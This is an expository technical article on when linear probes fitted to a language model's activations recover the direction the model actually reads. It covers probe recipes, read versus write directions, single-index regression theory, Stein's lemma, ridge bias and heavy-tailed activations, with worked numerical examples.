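# When linear probes recover the feature that drives a model's behaviour

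## What a linear probe measures and what it would mean to find the driving feature

A linear probe is a small statistical model fitted to a neural network's internal states. It takes the numbers that the network holds partway through a computation, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results to predict something, such as whether a restaurant review is positive or what year a person was born. Probes take little compute to fit, and their weights define a direction in the space of those internal states. Researchers in interpretability (the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs) would like the network itself to use that direction. Sometimes it does, but a probe can be just as accurate when its direction merely correlates with whatever the network uses.

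### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network transforms its input through a series of layers. The activation, written h, is the vector of numbers the network computes at one layer and one position in the input. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one activation per token at every layer. In Llama-2-7B, a model often used in this literature, each activation has 4,096 entries.

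The layers of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, which *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads its input from this sum and adds its output to it. This makes directions a natural unit of analysis. A layer writes along a vector when it adds a multiple of that vector to the stream, and it reads along a vector when its result depends on the sum of the stream's entries weighted by that vector.

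### Four ways to get a direction

A researcher runs n reviews through a language model that answers whether a review is positive. The researcher records the activation vector h at the last token of each review and labels the review y = 1 if it is positive and y = 0 if it is negative. The probe predicts y as w·h + b. The vector w is the probe direction, and its length usually does not matter.

The least squares probe minimises the sum of squared prediction errors. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations and c for the vector of covariances between the entries of h and the target y. Then

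w = Σ⁻¹c.

Ridge regression adds a cost λ‖w‖² to the same sum, which discourages large weights:

w = (Σ + (λ/n)I)⁻¹c,

where I is the identity matrix. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out what the penalty does along each principal component of the activations (a set of mutually uncorrelated directions, which one can rank by how much the activations vary along them). The weight on a component equals its covariance with the target divided by its variance plus λ/n. Without the penalty, a component along which the activations barely vary can get a huge weight on the strength of a tiny covariance. With a very large penalty the variances stop mattering and w points along c.

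Logistic regression suits yes-or-no targets. With ỹ = +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, it picks the w and b that minimise the average of

log(1 + exp(−ỹ(w·h + b))),

and a computer has to search for the minimum because no closed formula exists. The mean difference needs no search at all:

w = μ₁ − μ₀,

the average activation over positive reviews minus the average over negative ones.

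These recipes are closely related. For a 0/1 target, c is a positive multiple of μ₁ − μ₀, so raising the ridge penalty from zero to infinity turns the probe from the least squares direction to the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, base their experiments on this path, using the within-class covariance, which yields the same directions. They also note that logistic regression has the same ideal direction as least squares if the two classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance. When there are fewer examples than dimensions and a hyperplane can separate the classes, logistic regression instead approaches the direction with the widest gap between the classes as its own penalty goes to zero.

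### Reading and writing along different directions

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the activation has only two entries. Let s be the sentiment of the review, +1 or −1, and let t measure how emphatic the writing is, with mean 0 and variance 1 and no relation to s. Earlier layers write sentiment along (1, 0) and emphasis along (1, 1), so that

h = s(1, 0) + t(1, 1) = (s + t, t).

A later layer that used only the first entry would get sentiment mixed with emphasis. To get sentiment alone, it has to subtract the second entry from the first, which is u·h with u = (1, −1).

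The example now contains two vectors that could each pass for "the sentiment direction". The write direction v = (1, 0) is the one along which the activation moves when the sentiment changes and all else stays fixed. The read direction u = (1, −1) is the one for which the later layers' output depends on the activation through u·h. They sit 45 degrees apart. The four recipes, applied to a large sample of such reviews with the true sentiment as target, split between them:

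| Recipe | Direction it returns | Angle to v |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (1, −1) | 45° |
| Ridge, with λ/n = 1 | (2, −1) | 27° |
| Logistic regression, negligible penalty | (1, −1) | 45° |
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | 0° |

Which of these counts as correct depends on what the researcher is looking for. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) discuss nearly the same case, where truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature lies along another that is not perpendicular to it. They consider logistic regression's tilt away from the truth direction a weakness and recommend the mean difference. That is right if the goal is to find v, but if the goal is to find u, the tilt makes the probe correct. Neuroimaging has a related distinction between a decoder's filter and its pattern.

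Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, prove a version of this split for the last step of a language model, where the model scores each possible next word by a weighted sum of the final activation. Under their definitions, each concept has one vector for measurement and another for intervention. The measurement vector gives the log-odds between two words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen". Adding the intervention vector to the activation raises the probability of the concept without changing any other concept that can vary independently of it. The intervention vector must therefore be perpendicular to the measurement vectors of those other concepts. The toy example follows this rule, since emphasis has the read direction (0, 1) and a push along v = (1, 0) leaves the emphasis reading unchanged.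 A push along u = (1, −1) raises the sentiment reading by 2 but also lowers the emphasis reading by 1.

The 45-degree angle means less than it seems to, because it depends on the coordinates used. If we re-express every activation as h′ = Ah for some invertible matrix A, then v becomes Av, but u must become A⁻ᵀu (the inverse transpose of A times u) to keep the value of u·h the same. Park and colleagues show that, given enough concepts that vary freely, a suitable inner product (the rule that defines angles and lengths) makes the two kinds of vector coincide. Sadeghi and Becker treat the two kinds differently when they carry directions from one language model to another. They send a steering direction through the map from the first model to the second, and a probe through the transpose of the map that runs the other way, because a steering direction is a displacement and a probe is a scoring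 rule, even though both are lists of d numbers.

### Label targets and output targets

The researcher must also choose what the probe should predict, and papers often don't discuss this choice. A label target is a fact about the input that the researcher supplies, such as the star rating that came with a review. An output target is what the model produced, such as the probability it assigned to "positive". If the model classifies 95 out of 100 reviews correctly, the two targets agree on those 95, so an accurate probe for either target will also score well on the other.

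The probe's direction differs from the model's read direction when the model gets its answers from a feature other than the one the probe was fitted to predict. Suppose a bad sentiment model's later layers ignore the sentiment s and answer "positive" whenever a review is emphatic, so that its read direction is (0, 1). A least squares probe fitted to the star ratings still returns (1, −1) and predicts the ratings without error, even though the model doesn't use that direction. If the probe is instead fitted to the model's own output, which we take to be the emphasis t, least squares returns the model's read direction, (0, 1).

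Published studies use both targets. Emneby and colleagues fit their birth-year probes to the true year, which they note departs from earlier work by Heinzerling and Inui, whose data they use. Sadeghi and Becker take their sentiment labels from Yelp reviews, but for a concept they call "unknown" they base the labels on whether each model itself answered a factual question correctly in any of six attempts.

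The labels also don't determine which feature the probe has found. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the dataset contains only people's names, some of them politicians, a feature that responds to all political content would fit the labels as well as one specific to politicians. If it contains politicians' names and random tokens, a feature for people in general would fit them almost as well.

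### An exact meaning for "the feature that drives the output"

Statistics has a model in which the phrase is precise. In the single-index model,

y = g(u·h) + ε,

where y is the output, u is a fixed vector, g is an unknown curve called the link function, and ε is noise that averages to zero whatever the value of h. For the review model g might be an S-shaped curve that turns a sentiment score into a probability. *Learning functions varying along a central subspace* (2020) offers an example from far outside machine learning: a standard model of a solar cell has five input parameters, but the maximum power depends on only one linear combination of them. Moving h in any direction perpendicular to u changes nothing about the expected output. The driving feature is u·h, and the question whether a probe has found it becomes the question whether w is parallel to u.

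The probe's direction only has to be parallel to u, since the length of u is arbitrary and doubling u while stretching g to match gives the same outputs. A trained network without random sampling is deterministic, but a probe reads only one activation at one position, and the output may depend on other positions too. The single-index model puts that remaining influence into the noise term ε, which is harmless only if it averages out at every value of h.

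The data can also make it impossible to identify the driving feature. If every review in the sample were equally emphatic, t would be constant, and (1, −1)·h and (1, 0)·h would differ only by a constant. Both would fit the output perfectly, so no amount of such data could tell them apart. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) gives a sufficient condition for the relevant directions to be well defined, namely that the possible inputs fill an open, convex region of the space. Activations from a narrow set of prompts may fall far short of this condition. The only way to separate the candidates is then to put the network into states that the prompts never produce.

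Even with good data, a fitted direction need not equal u. Plain least squares recovers u, even when g is unknown, if the activations follow an elliptical distribution (one that becomes rotationally symmetric after centring and a linear rescaling) and the output has an overall linear trend along u·h. *Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model* (2016) traces this use of least squares to Brillinger in 1983. The linear trend can be absent even when u drives the output completely. Suppose the model's task were to flag extreme reviews, glowing or scathing, so that g(z) = z². As Bruna and Hsu explain, the covariance between h and the output is then zero for Gaussian activations, because the positive and negative contributions cancel.

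When several directions matter, the multi-index model replaces u·h with a few weighted sums, y = g(Lh) + ε, where L is a matrix with one row per direction. Suppose the model outputs "positive" only if the reviewer liked both the food and the service. The output depends on a plane in activation space. The data determine that plane but no particular pair of axes inside it, because a change in g can offset any change of axes. A single probe direction can at best lie in the plane. Emneby and colleagues study this case in a small transformer that tracks probabilities over three hidden states. The three probabilities sum to one, so two directions carry all the information, and the study compares whole planes using the angles between them.

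It is also possible that no small set of directions captures the feature. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, replacing the usual linear output step with a small nonlinear network. That network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers more regularly, in a circle, and the probe succeeded in exactly those runs. Saurez and colleagues conclude that ordinary transformers have linear structure because their layers communicate through linear maps. Their argument is limited by their definition of a feature, which requires that a linear map can read it out. This excludes features that a layer's nonlinear part combines from many directions.

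### Steering, removal and interchange

Three kinds of experiment test a direction by changing the activation mid-computation and watching the output. For a direction w of length one:

- Steering adds a multiple of the direction, replacing h by h + aw for some strength a.
- A removal test deletes the component along the direction, replacing h by h − (w·h)w, and checks whether the behaviour changes.
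- An interchange replaces that component with the value it takes on another input, the source, so that h becomes h + (w·h_source − w·h)w.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) turns the last of these, interchange, into a training method. It adjusts w by gradient descent until interchanges along w produce the output implied by the source input, so it selects the direction for its effects. A cruder method swaps the entire activation. Marks and Tegmark ran a model on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, inserted activations from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, and measured how far the answer moved toward "true". This shows which layer and token carry the relevant information but doesn't identify the direction.

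These tests can support different directions. In the review example (the version that reads sentiment correctly), v looks better under steering because steering along it changes only the sentiment reading. Under interchange, u looks better because an interchange along u gives the base review exactly the source's sentiment, while one along v also brings in the difference in emphasis between the two reviews. Removal along u eliminates the sentiment reading. Removal along v leaves h = (0, t), from which the later layers compute −t, so the model's answer now depends on emphasis, which it ignored before.

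### Why decoding well does not show use

Decodability is how well a probe predicts its target from the activations. A feature can be perfectly decodable without affecting the model's answer. In the two-entry example, the second entry of h equals t, so a probe can predict emphasis perfectly, but the sentiment model's answer does not depend on t.

In the founding work on probes, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio introduced the name and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They used probes to test only whether information about some factor is present at a given point. They fitted classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and found that the error fell almost steadily with depth. But a probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information. On handwritten digits, probes on an untrained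 network with random weights cut the error from 8% to 2%, although that network had not learned to use the digit's identity for anything.

Others had fitted classifiers to word vectors for similar purposes in 2015, and over the next few years the technique spread through language research, where some studies took a successful linear probe as a sign that the model used the property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) critically reviews this history up to 2021. Belinkov's main criticism is that researchers train the probe and the model separately, so the probe's accuracy carries no information about whether the model uses the property in its predictions. Some of the other concerns he covers apply less to linear probes. For instance, Hewitt and Liang had checked for memorisation by fitting probes to random labels, and found that linear probes mostly pass. The intervention studies available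 to Belinkov had conflicting results. One used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations, which improved its subject–verb agreement. Another removed properties that probes could decode well and found that this did not always hurt the model much.

Later work has added clear cases of this mismatch. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studies a language model that infers how expert its conversation partner is. The partner's expertise is easiest to decode at layer 8, but changing it there has no effect, while the same change made past the network's midpoint recovers most of the effect. The evidence comes from one model and 28 base conversations that the model itself generated, so the layers may not carry over. The mechanism is still plausible because layers add to the residual stream, and what an early layer adds tends to stay decodable whether or not later layers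 use it.

A probe can also fail to recover a feature that drives the model's behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activations of the tokens that cover the objects flips the answer, yet probes there recover little of the count. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from these tokens, but swapping their activations no longer affects the answer.

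## The proof that least squares finds the read direction under elliptical symmetry

Least squares fits a straight line, but a network's output may depend on u·h through a step, a plateau or an S-shaped curve. For some distributions of activations, this mismatch changes only the length of the fitted vector, which still points exactly along u. Brillinger proved this for Gaussian activations in 1983. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, extended the result to elliptical distributions and to many fitting methods besides least squares.

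### The theorem and its proof

Let the output follow the single-index model, y = g(u·h) + ε. Subtract the mean from the activations so that they average to zero too. Now sort the inputs by their reading s = u·h and average the activations within each group. The linearity condition requires these group averages to lie on a straight line through the origin:

E[h | u·h = s] = s·a

for some fixed vector a. If the condition holds and Σ is invertible, the least squares vector is

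w = Σ⁻¹c = κu, with κ = Cov(u·h, y) / Var(u·h).

The constant κ is the slope one would get by regressing the output on the reading alone. The proof has three steps.

1. Find a. Multiply both sides of the condition by s and average over all inputs. The left side becomes E[h(u·h)] = Σu, and the right side becomes a times the variance of the reading, uᵀΣu. So a = Σu / (uᵀΣu).
2. Compute c = E[hy]. The noise drops out because it averages to zero at every h, which leaves E[h g(u·h)]. Within a group of inputs that share a reading, g(u·h) is a single number, so we can put the group's average activation in place of h. This gives c = E[(u·h) g(u·h)]·a = κΣu.
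3. Multiply by Σ⁻¹ to get w = κu.

The shape of g affects only κ. Goldstein, Minsker and Wei (2016), in *Structured signal recovery from non-linear and heavy-tailed measurements*, prove a version in which g can be discontinuous and the noise can enter inside g. If the output depends on the activation only through u·h, a researcher could therefore fit the probability that the model assigns to "positive", the log-odds, or the model's sampled answer, and get the same direction with different values of κ. *The linearity condition and adaptive estimation in single-index regressions* (2010) proves that, under the linearity condition, one can estimate u as efficiently as if one knew g.

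Step 2 also shows that the covariance direction c is parallel to Σu, as is the mean difference for a yes-or-no output. The average activation moves along Σu as the reading rises, and this direction generally differs from u when the entries of the activation correlate. Plain least squares recovers the direction of u because it multiplies c by Σ⁻¹, which the other recipes do not.

### Which distributions satisfy the condition

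Goldstein and colleagues define a mean-zero elliptical distribution as one generated by picking a point uniformly on the unit sphere, multiplying it by a random length chosen independently of the point, and applying a fixed linear map. The distribution of the length determines the tails. The multivariate t differs from the Gaussian in having a length distribution that occasionally produces very long vectors.

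Every such distribution with finite variance satisfies the linearity condition, for every u. To see why, write h = Σ^{1/2}z, where z has the identity as its covariance matrix and a rotationally symmetric distribution. The reading becomes u·h = β·z, with β = Σ^{1/2}u. Now reflect each z across the line through β, which keeps the part along β and flips the sign of everything perpendicular to it. The reflection changes neither the distribution of z, by symmetry, nor the reading. Within each group, then, the perpendicular part has the same average as its own negative, so that average is zero. What remains is

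E[z | β·z = s] = sβ / ‖β‖²,

and multiplying by Σ^{1/2} turns this into s·Σu / (uᵀΣu), the straight line that the theorem needs.

Σ and c exist only if the variance is finite, which for the multivariate t requires more than two degrees of freedom (the parameter that controls how heavy its tails are). When the variance is finite, the heavy tails of elliptical distributions do not bias least squares, but they make averages over a finite sample erratic. Goldstein and colleagues deal with this by capping the influence of extreme observations. In their simulation of 128 observations in 512 dimensions, where the output gave only the sign of the reading, the capped estimator clearly beat the Lasso, a version of least squares that penalises the absolute size of the weights. Their method requires the covariance matrix in advance. *Structured Recovery with Heavy-tailed Measurements* (Wei, 2018) removes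 that requirement for elliptical data with slightly more than four finite moments.

Conversely, if standardised data satisfy the condition for every direction, their distribution must be rotationally symmetric, as Leeb (2013) recalls in *On the conditional distributions of low-dimensional projections from high-dimensional data*. But the theorem needs the condition only for the network's own u, and a distribution far from elliptical can satisfy it for that one direction. Steinberger and Leeb (2014), in *On conditional moments of high-dimensional random vectors given lower-dimensional projections*, give the example of statistically independent coordinates with a conditioning direction that picks out one of them. The other coordinates then average to zero at every reading, whatever the shape of their distributions.

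### Gaussian activations: the probe is the average gradient

For Gaussian activations there is a stronger result, which does not assume a single read direction. Let F be the whole computation from the activation to the output, and let ∇F(h) be its gradient, the vector of the output's sensitivities to each entry of h. Stein's lemma states that

Σ⁻¹Cov(h, F(h)) = E[∇F(h)].

The left side is the least squares vector. The derivation rests on a property of the Gaussian density p, namely that ∇p(h) = −Σ⁻¹h p(h). Substituting this into the left side gives

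Σ⁻¹E[hF(h)] = −∫F(h)∇p(h) dh = ∫p(h)∇F(h) dh.

The last step is integration by parts. Its boundary terms vanish because the density falls to zero much faster than any ordinary network's output grows. Kinks in F, like the corner of a ReLU (the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged), do not invalidate this step.

If the output depends only on u·h, the gradient at every input is g′(u·h)u, so the average gradient is a multiple of u and κ is the average slope of g. If the output depends on many directions, w is a combination of them, each weighted in proportion to its average local effect.

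The lemma also links the probe to steering. If a researcher adds a small multiple a of some vector v to the activation on every input, the average output changes by approximately a·E[∇F(h)]·v, which equals a(w·v). So a probe fitted without any intervention predicts the average effect of a small intervention, but not the effect on an individual input or the effect of a large intervention.

In a transformer, the output usually also depends on activations at other token positions. If those activations correlate with h, the lemma still holds, but for the average output at each value of h. The gradient of that average combines the effect of h with the effects of the correlated activations, so the probe doesn't predict the effect of changing h alone, even if h is Gaussian.

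### Other elliptical distributions and other losses

Stein published his lemma in 1981 for two jointly Gaussian variables. *Expressions for joint moments of elliptical distributions* (2020) credits the later extensions to Liu, who covered Gaussian vectors in 1994, and to Landsman and Nešlehová, who covered elliptical vectors in 2008. For an elliptical distribution the least squares vector is a weighted average of the gradient,

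w = E[r(h)∇F(h)],

where the weight r(h) averages to one and depends only on how far h lies from the mean, measured by q = hᵀΣ⁻¹h. For the multivariate t with ν degrees of freedom in d dimensions, the weight works out to

r(h) = (ν − 2 + q) / (ν − 2 + d).

The average of q is d. With ν = 5 and the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2-7B, an input at twice the typical distance from the mean gets about four times the typical weight. As ν grows, the distribution approaches the Gaussian and the weights approach one. This weighting is one of several valid choices. *Stein's density method for multivariate continuous distributions* (2021) constructs a family of them for elliptical distributions, most of which use a matrix instead of the single number r(h).

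The weights change only the length of w when there is a single read direction, but when there are several, they tilt the probe toward features whose effect is strongest on extreme inputs. Two researchers who correctly fit least squares to the same network could therefore get different directions if they used prompt distributions with different tails.

Logistic regression and other methods with a convex loss have the same guarantee, by a different proof. For any candidate probe w, the linearity condition implies that the average score w·h among inputs with the same reading u·h is k(u·h), where k = wᵀΣu / (uᵀΣu). Replacing w with ku therefore replaces each score with its group average. A convex function's value at an average is never higher than the average of its values (Jensen's inequality), so the expected loss cannot rise. With a strictly convex loss such as the logistic, it falls unless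 w already pointed along u. This proof needs slightly more than mean-zero noise, because the output must be independent of the activation once the reading is fixed.

A ridge penalty can invalidate this argument. Replacing w by ku never increases the loss, but in some coordinates ku is longer than w and so has a larger penalty.

### A worked example, and what ridge does to it

In this example, two Gaussian coordinates, h₁ and h₂, each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The later layers read only h₁, through a ReLU, so u = (1, 0) and y = max(h₁, 0).

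The gradient of the output is (1, 0) when h₁ is positive and (0, 0) otherwise. Each case occurs half the time, so Stein's lemma gives w = (0.5, 0). Direct calculation gives the same result. The covariance of h₁ with the output is 0.5, that of h₂ is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and multiplying (0.5, 0.4) by Σ⁻¹ gives (0.5, 0).

| Recipe | Vector | Angle to u | Correlation of w·h with u·h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (0.50, 0) | 0° | 1.000 |
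| Ridge, λ/n = 0.1 | (0.40, 0.07) | 9.9° | 0.996 |
| Ridge, λ/n = 1 | (0.20, 0.12) | 30.5° | 0.972 |
| Covariance direction | (0.50, 0.40) | 38.7° | 0.960 |

The second coordinate has no effect on the output, but ridge and the covariance direction both put weight on it because it is correlated with the first. This error is hard to notice from a probe's accuracy. As the last column shows, a probe that is 30 degrees off has scores that correlate at 0.97 with the true reading.

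The principal components explain the tilt. Under the theorem's conditions, ridge returns

w = κ(Σ + (λ/n)I)⁻¹Σu,

which multiplies the part of u along a component with variance σ² by σ² / (σ² + λ/n). In the example, the component (1, 1) has variance 1.8 and the component (1, −1) has variance 0.2, and u contains equal amounts of both. With λ/n = 1, ridge keeps 64% of the (1, 1) part but only 17% of the (1, −1) part, so the probe swings toward (1, 1). Ridge leaves the direction alone only if every component that u uses has the same variance. If the theorem's conditions hold and data are unlimited, then, regularisation can only add error.

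Ridge is useful because data are limited in practice. *Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model* gives an error proportional to √(d/n) for the least squares direction. With 4,096 dimensions, it takes about 410,000 inputs to bring √(d/n) down to 0.1. Most of the sampling error falls along low-variance components, which ridge shrinks most. In the example, the error along these components would be about three times as large as along the high-variance one if the noise were uniform. The penalty enters the formula as λ/n, so the effect of a fixed λ shrinks as the sample grows. In experiments on language models, ridge often improves the direction, which suggests that either the samples are too small or the activations violate the theorem's conditions.

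### Cases where the theorem returns nothing, or too little

If the constant κ is zero, so is the least squares vector. This happens for the model that flags extreme reviews, where g(s) = s², or with any other even curve, whenever the reading is distributed symmetrically around zero. Wei's assumptions explicitly exclude this case. On a finite sample the fit still returns a vector, but it is entirely sampling noise, and only its near-zero accuracy shows this. Whether κ is zero depends on the inputs as well as the curve. For Gaussian readings with mean m, the average slope of s² is 2m, so a probe on the extreme-review model would find u if the sample leaned toward glowing reviews, but not if glowing and scathing reviews balanced.

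Methods that use more than averages can find u even then. In *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, Xu and Yu (2025) simulated an output equal to the fourth power of one of ten Gaussian inputs, plus noise, with 100 observations. Sliced inverse regression, which compares the average input across different levels of the output, missed the direction by a typical angle of about 39 degrees. A method that compares variances missed by about 13 degrees, and a small neural network whose first layer outputs only one weighted sum of the inputs missed by about 5. Xu and Yu also prove that such a network finds the right directions without any linearity condition, given enough data. Their simulations had at most 30 inputs, so it is unclear how much data the network would need with thousands of inputs.

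When several directions drive the output, least squares still returns a single vector. Suppose y = g(u₁·h, u₂·h) plus noise, and the average activation given both readings is linear in them. By the same proof, w lies in the plane of u₁ and u₂. If the activations are Gaussian, Stein's lemma implies that w is the sum of the two directions, each weighted by the average slope of g along it. For a model that answers "positive" only if the reviewer liked both the food and the service, with the two readings distributed alike, w is proportional to u₁ + u₂. For an output of (u₁·h) + (u₂·h)², with readings that average to zero, w is u₁ alone, even though the output also depends on u₂.

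The guarantee also applies only to a probe fitted to the model's output. If the probe is fitted to a label instead, least squares returns the direction through which the label depends on h, whether or not the model uses that direction.

Selecting inputs can also break the linearity condition. *Surrogate Aided Unsupervised Recovery of Sparse Signals in Single Index Models* (2017) keeps only records with extreme values of a stand-in variable, so it has to assume linearity within that selected group. A probe fitted only to one-star and five-star reviews needs the same assumption. Selecting on the reading u·h itself does not break the condition, because it does not change the average activation at any reading that remains.

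### Hall and Li's result for high dimensions

Real activations are unlikely to be exactly elliptical, so it matters how much an approximate version of the condition is worth. Let r(s) now be the gap between the average activation at reading s and the straight line. Repeating the proof with this gap included gives

w = κu + Σ⁻¹E[r(u·h) g(u·h)].

The gap is uncorrelated with the reading by construction, so only the curved part of g contributes to the error. The error is therefore small when the network's output is nearly linear in u·h over the inputs used, even if the activations are far from elliptically symmetric. But the factor Σ⁻¹ magnifies any error along directions in which the activations barely vary, so a gap too small to notice in the activations can still turn the probe far from the read direction.

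Hall and Li published a result in 1993 that seems to make the gap disappear in high dimensions. Samworth (2016), in *Peter Hall's work on high-dimensional data and classification*, gives it in this form. Standardise the data to z, with mean zero and identity covariance, and draw a direction γ uniformly at random from the unit sphere. Then, under mild conditions,

‖E[z | γ·z = t]‖² − t² → 0

in probability as the number of dimensions grows. The average of z at γ·z = t always has a component of exactly t along γ. Subtracting t² leaves the squared length of the part perpendicular to γ, and this is zero when the linearity condition holds. Samworth concludes that ordinary linear regression can often recover a direction approximately even when the link is unknown and the data are not symmetric. A random direction mixes thousands of coordinates in small amounts, so its value reveals little about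 any particular structure in the data.

Leeb proves a version that covers most readings at once, and he gives conditions that are easier to check. They hold for independent coordinates with bounded densities and enough finite moments, and for some dependent coordinates. The data must not concentrate too heavily in particular directions, but activations from a narrow set of prompts may well do so.

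Steinberger and Leeb add explicit error bounds for a finite number of dimensions, but these are weak at the size of a language model. For a single direction in 4,096 dimensions, their upper bound on a probability is above 2 even with the most favourable constants the theorem allows, so it rules out nothing. The bound would drop below 1 only beyond 100 million dimensions. Steinberger and Leeb point out that extra assumptions about the tails could improve it dramatically, so the approximation may be good in far fewer dimensions than the current bound requires.

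The more serious problem is that the result holds for most directions drawn at random without regard to the data, whereas training fits the read direction to the data. A network with freshly initialised weights fits Hall and Li's setting, since its read directions (after standardisation) are close to random draws. Gradient descent then moves them toward whatever structure in the activations helps predict the target.

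Suppose the activations form two clusters in 4,096 dimensions. A random unit vector has an overlap of about 1/64 with the axis that joins the clusters, so the data look almost Gaussian along that vector. A network trained to tell the clusters apart would read along a direction with a large overlap. If that direction is partly but not fully aligned with the axis, it is one of the rare directions for which the condition can fail badly. Other equally rare directions satisfy the condition exactly, such as a direction along one coordinate in the example with independent coordinates.

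Leeb says that his theorem cannot certify any given direction, and Steinberger and Leeb write that their methods cannot handle one fixed direction together with one fixed distribution. A probe study has this problem because it involves one network, one set of prompts and one u. I would therefore treat Hall and Li's result as a reason to think recovery is possible without perfect symmetry, but not as evidence that it happened in a particular network.

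Researchers who suspect a violation can reweight the data. *Locally Linear Generalized Single Index Regression* (2026) uses weights, due to Newey and Ruud, that make the least squares slope proportional to the index direction whatever the link. But these weights depend on the density of the inputs, which is very hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions. Li and Duan proposed checking the inputs for elliptical symmetry as a routine part of regression diagnostics. Leeb describes a more targeted test by Li that takes a given direction and finds the other direction whose average bends most as the reading along the first changes. If the test finds a strong bend for a fitted probe, the probe has probably missed u, unless the output is close to linear. Finding no bend is less informative, because the test checks the condition at w, while the theorem requires it at u.

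## How heavy tails, clusters and sparse features break the proof

The effect of heavy tails on a probe depends on whether they scale the whole activation or differ between features. Under a multivariate t distribution, an extreme activation is an ordinary one with every entry multiplied by the same factor. The distribution stays elliptical, so if the variance is finite, heavy tails only make the estimate from a limited sample less accurate. In other data, the features have different tails. One feature might be zero on almost every input and huge on the rest, while another varies mildly all the time. Such data are not elliptical, and least squares can give a wrong direction however many inputs the researcher collects.

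### Elliptical heavy tails: the right direction, badly estimated

The error rate of √(d/n) for least squares in *Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model* rests partly on the assumption that ‖h‖²y² has a finite average. A bounded output, such as a probability, makes that assumption easy to meet but does not secure the rate by itself. The fitted line keeps rising where the output levels off, so long activations leave large residuals. For mean-zero activations, the error of the estimate is the inverse sample covariance times the sample average of

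h(y − κu·h),

and when y is bounded this product grows with the square of the activation's length. Under a multivariate t with three degrees of freedom its variance is infinite, and the error shrinks only like n^(−1/3). Cutting it tenfold takes 1,000 times as many inputs instead of 100.

Goldstein and colleagues transform the activations so that their covariance is the identity, then split each one into its length and its unit direction. The least squares formula multiplies the length by the output, and their estimator caps this product at a threshold that rises with the sample size. Besides elliptical activations and a nonzero κ, they assume that the uncapped product has slightly more than two finite moments. The error then exceeds a constant times βω/√n with a probability that falls exponentially in β, where ω measures how many candidate directions the researcher has left open. For Llama-2-7B,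 ω² is about d = 4,096 if u could be any direction, but at most about 73 if only five entries of u are nonzero and the researcher uses that fact. In their simulation, the capped estimator beat the Lasso with and without heavy-tailed noise in the outputs. The noise made the Lasso worse and left the capped estimator fairly stable. But there is no obvious reason for a read direction in the residual stream to have mostly zero entries, so a probe may gain this stability without needing less data.

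Wei's method does not need the covariance in advance. It shortens any activation that exceeds a maximum length, caps the output separately, and then runs penalised least squares. This achieves the same rate when u has few nonzero entries. The maximum length rises with the sample size, so the distortion from shortening activations fades as data accumulate. But the required sample size includes a term proportional to the largest variance of the activations along any direction, so the guarantee needs more samples when a few directions dominate.

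A more drastic option is to discard the lengths altogether. Luo, Wang and Tsai (2009), in *Contour projected dimension reduction*, whiten each activation (multiply it by Σ^(−1/2), which makes the covariance the identity) and then rescale it to length one. To see why this keeps the read direction, write the whitened activation as RU, where R is its length and U its unit direction. The reading becomes

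u·h = R(β·U), with β = Σ^(1/2)u.

In an elliptical distribution R is independent of U. Averaging the output over R at a fixed U therefore gives

E[y | U] = G(β·U), where G(t) = E[g(Rt)].

This is again a single-index model, with a different curve but the same β. U is uniform on the sphere, so it satisfies the linearity condition, and least squares on U returns a multiple of β. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) turns this into a multiple of u. The entries of U lie between −1 and 1, so every moment is finite and no single input can dominate the fit.

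Whitening still requires knowing the shape of the ellipse. Luo and colleagues define that shape through a scatter matrix, which exists even when the variance is infinite, but the ordinary sample covariance estimates it poorly when the tails are very heavy. Rescaling also destroys any information in the length. If the output is the squared length of the whitened activation, the unit directions do not help predict it. If the output is the sum of squares of every coordinate except the first, the rescaled data single out the first coordinate, the only one the output does not depend on. Luo and colleagues prove that such substitutions cannot happen when the number of directions the output depends on is less than half the number of dimensions, so they cannot happen in a model with one read direction.

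### Features with different tails: the wrong direction, precisely estimated

Suppose the review model uses two independent features. The first, x₁, is +10 if the reviewer calls a meal the best of their life (0.5% of reviews), −10 if they call it the worst (0.5%), and 0 otherwise. The second, x₂, is the review's general tone, +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both features have variance 1. The model computes s = x₁ + x₂, so u = (1, 1), and outputs the sign of s.

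The features are uncorrelated with variance 1, so Σ is the identity and each least squares weight is the feature's covariance with the output. In the 1% of reviews where x₁ is nonzero, it determines the sign, so its covariance with the output is 0.01 × 10 = 0.10. In the other 99%, the output equals x₂, so the covariance of x₂ with the output is 0.99. Least squares returns (0.10, 0.99), which is 39.2° from the read direction. If the model instead outputs s³, the weights are E[x₁⁴] + 3 = 103 and E[x₂⁴] + 3 = 4, and the probe is 42.8° from the read direction, on the other side.

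| Output g(s) | Least squares vector | Angle to (1, 1) | Overweighted feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | (1, 1) | 0° | neither |
| tanh(s/20) | (0.046, 0.050) | 2.2° | x₂, slightly |
| tanh(s) | (0.10, 0.75) | 37.4° | x₂ |
| sign(s) | (0.10, 0.99) | 39.2° | x₂ |
| max(s, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0° | neither |
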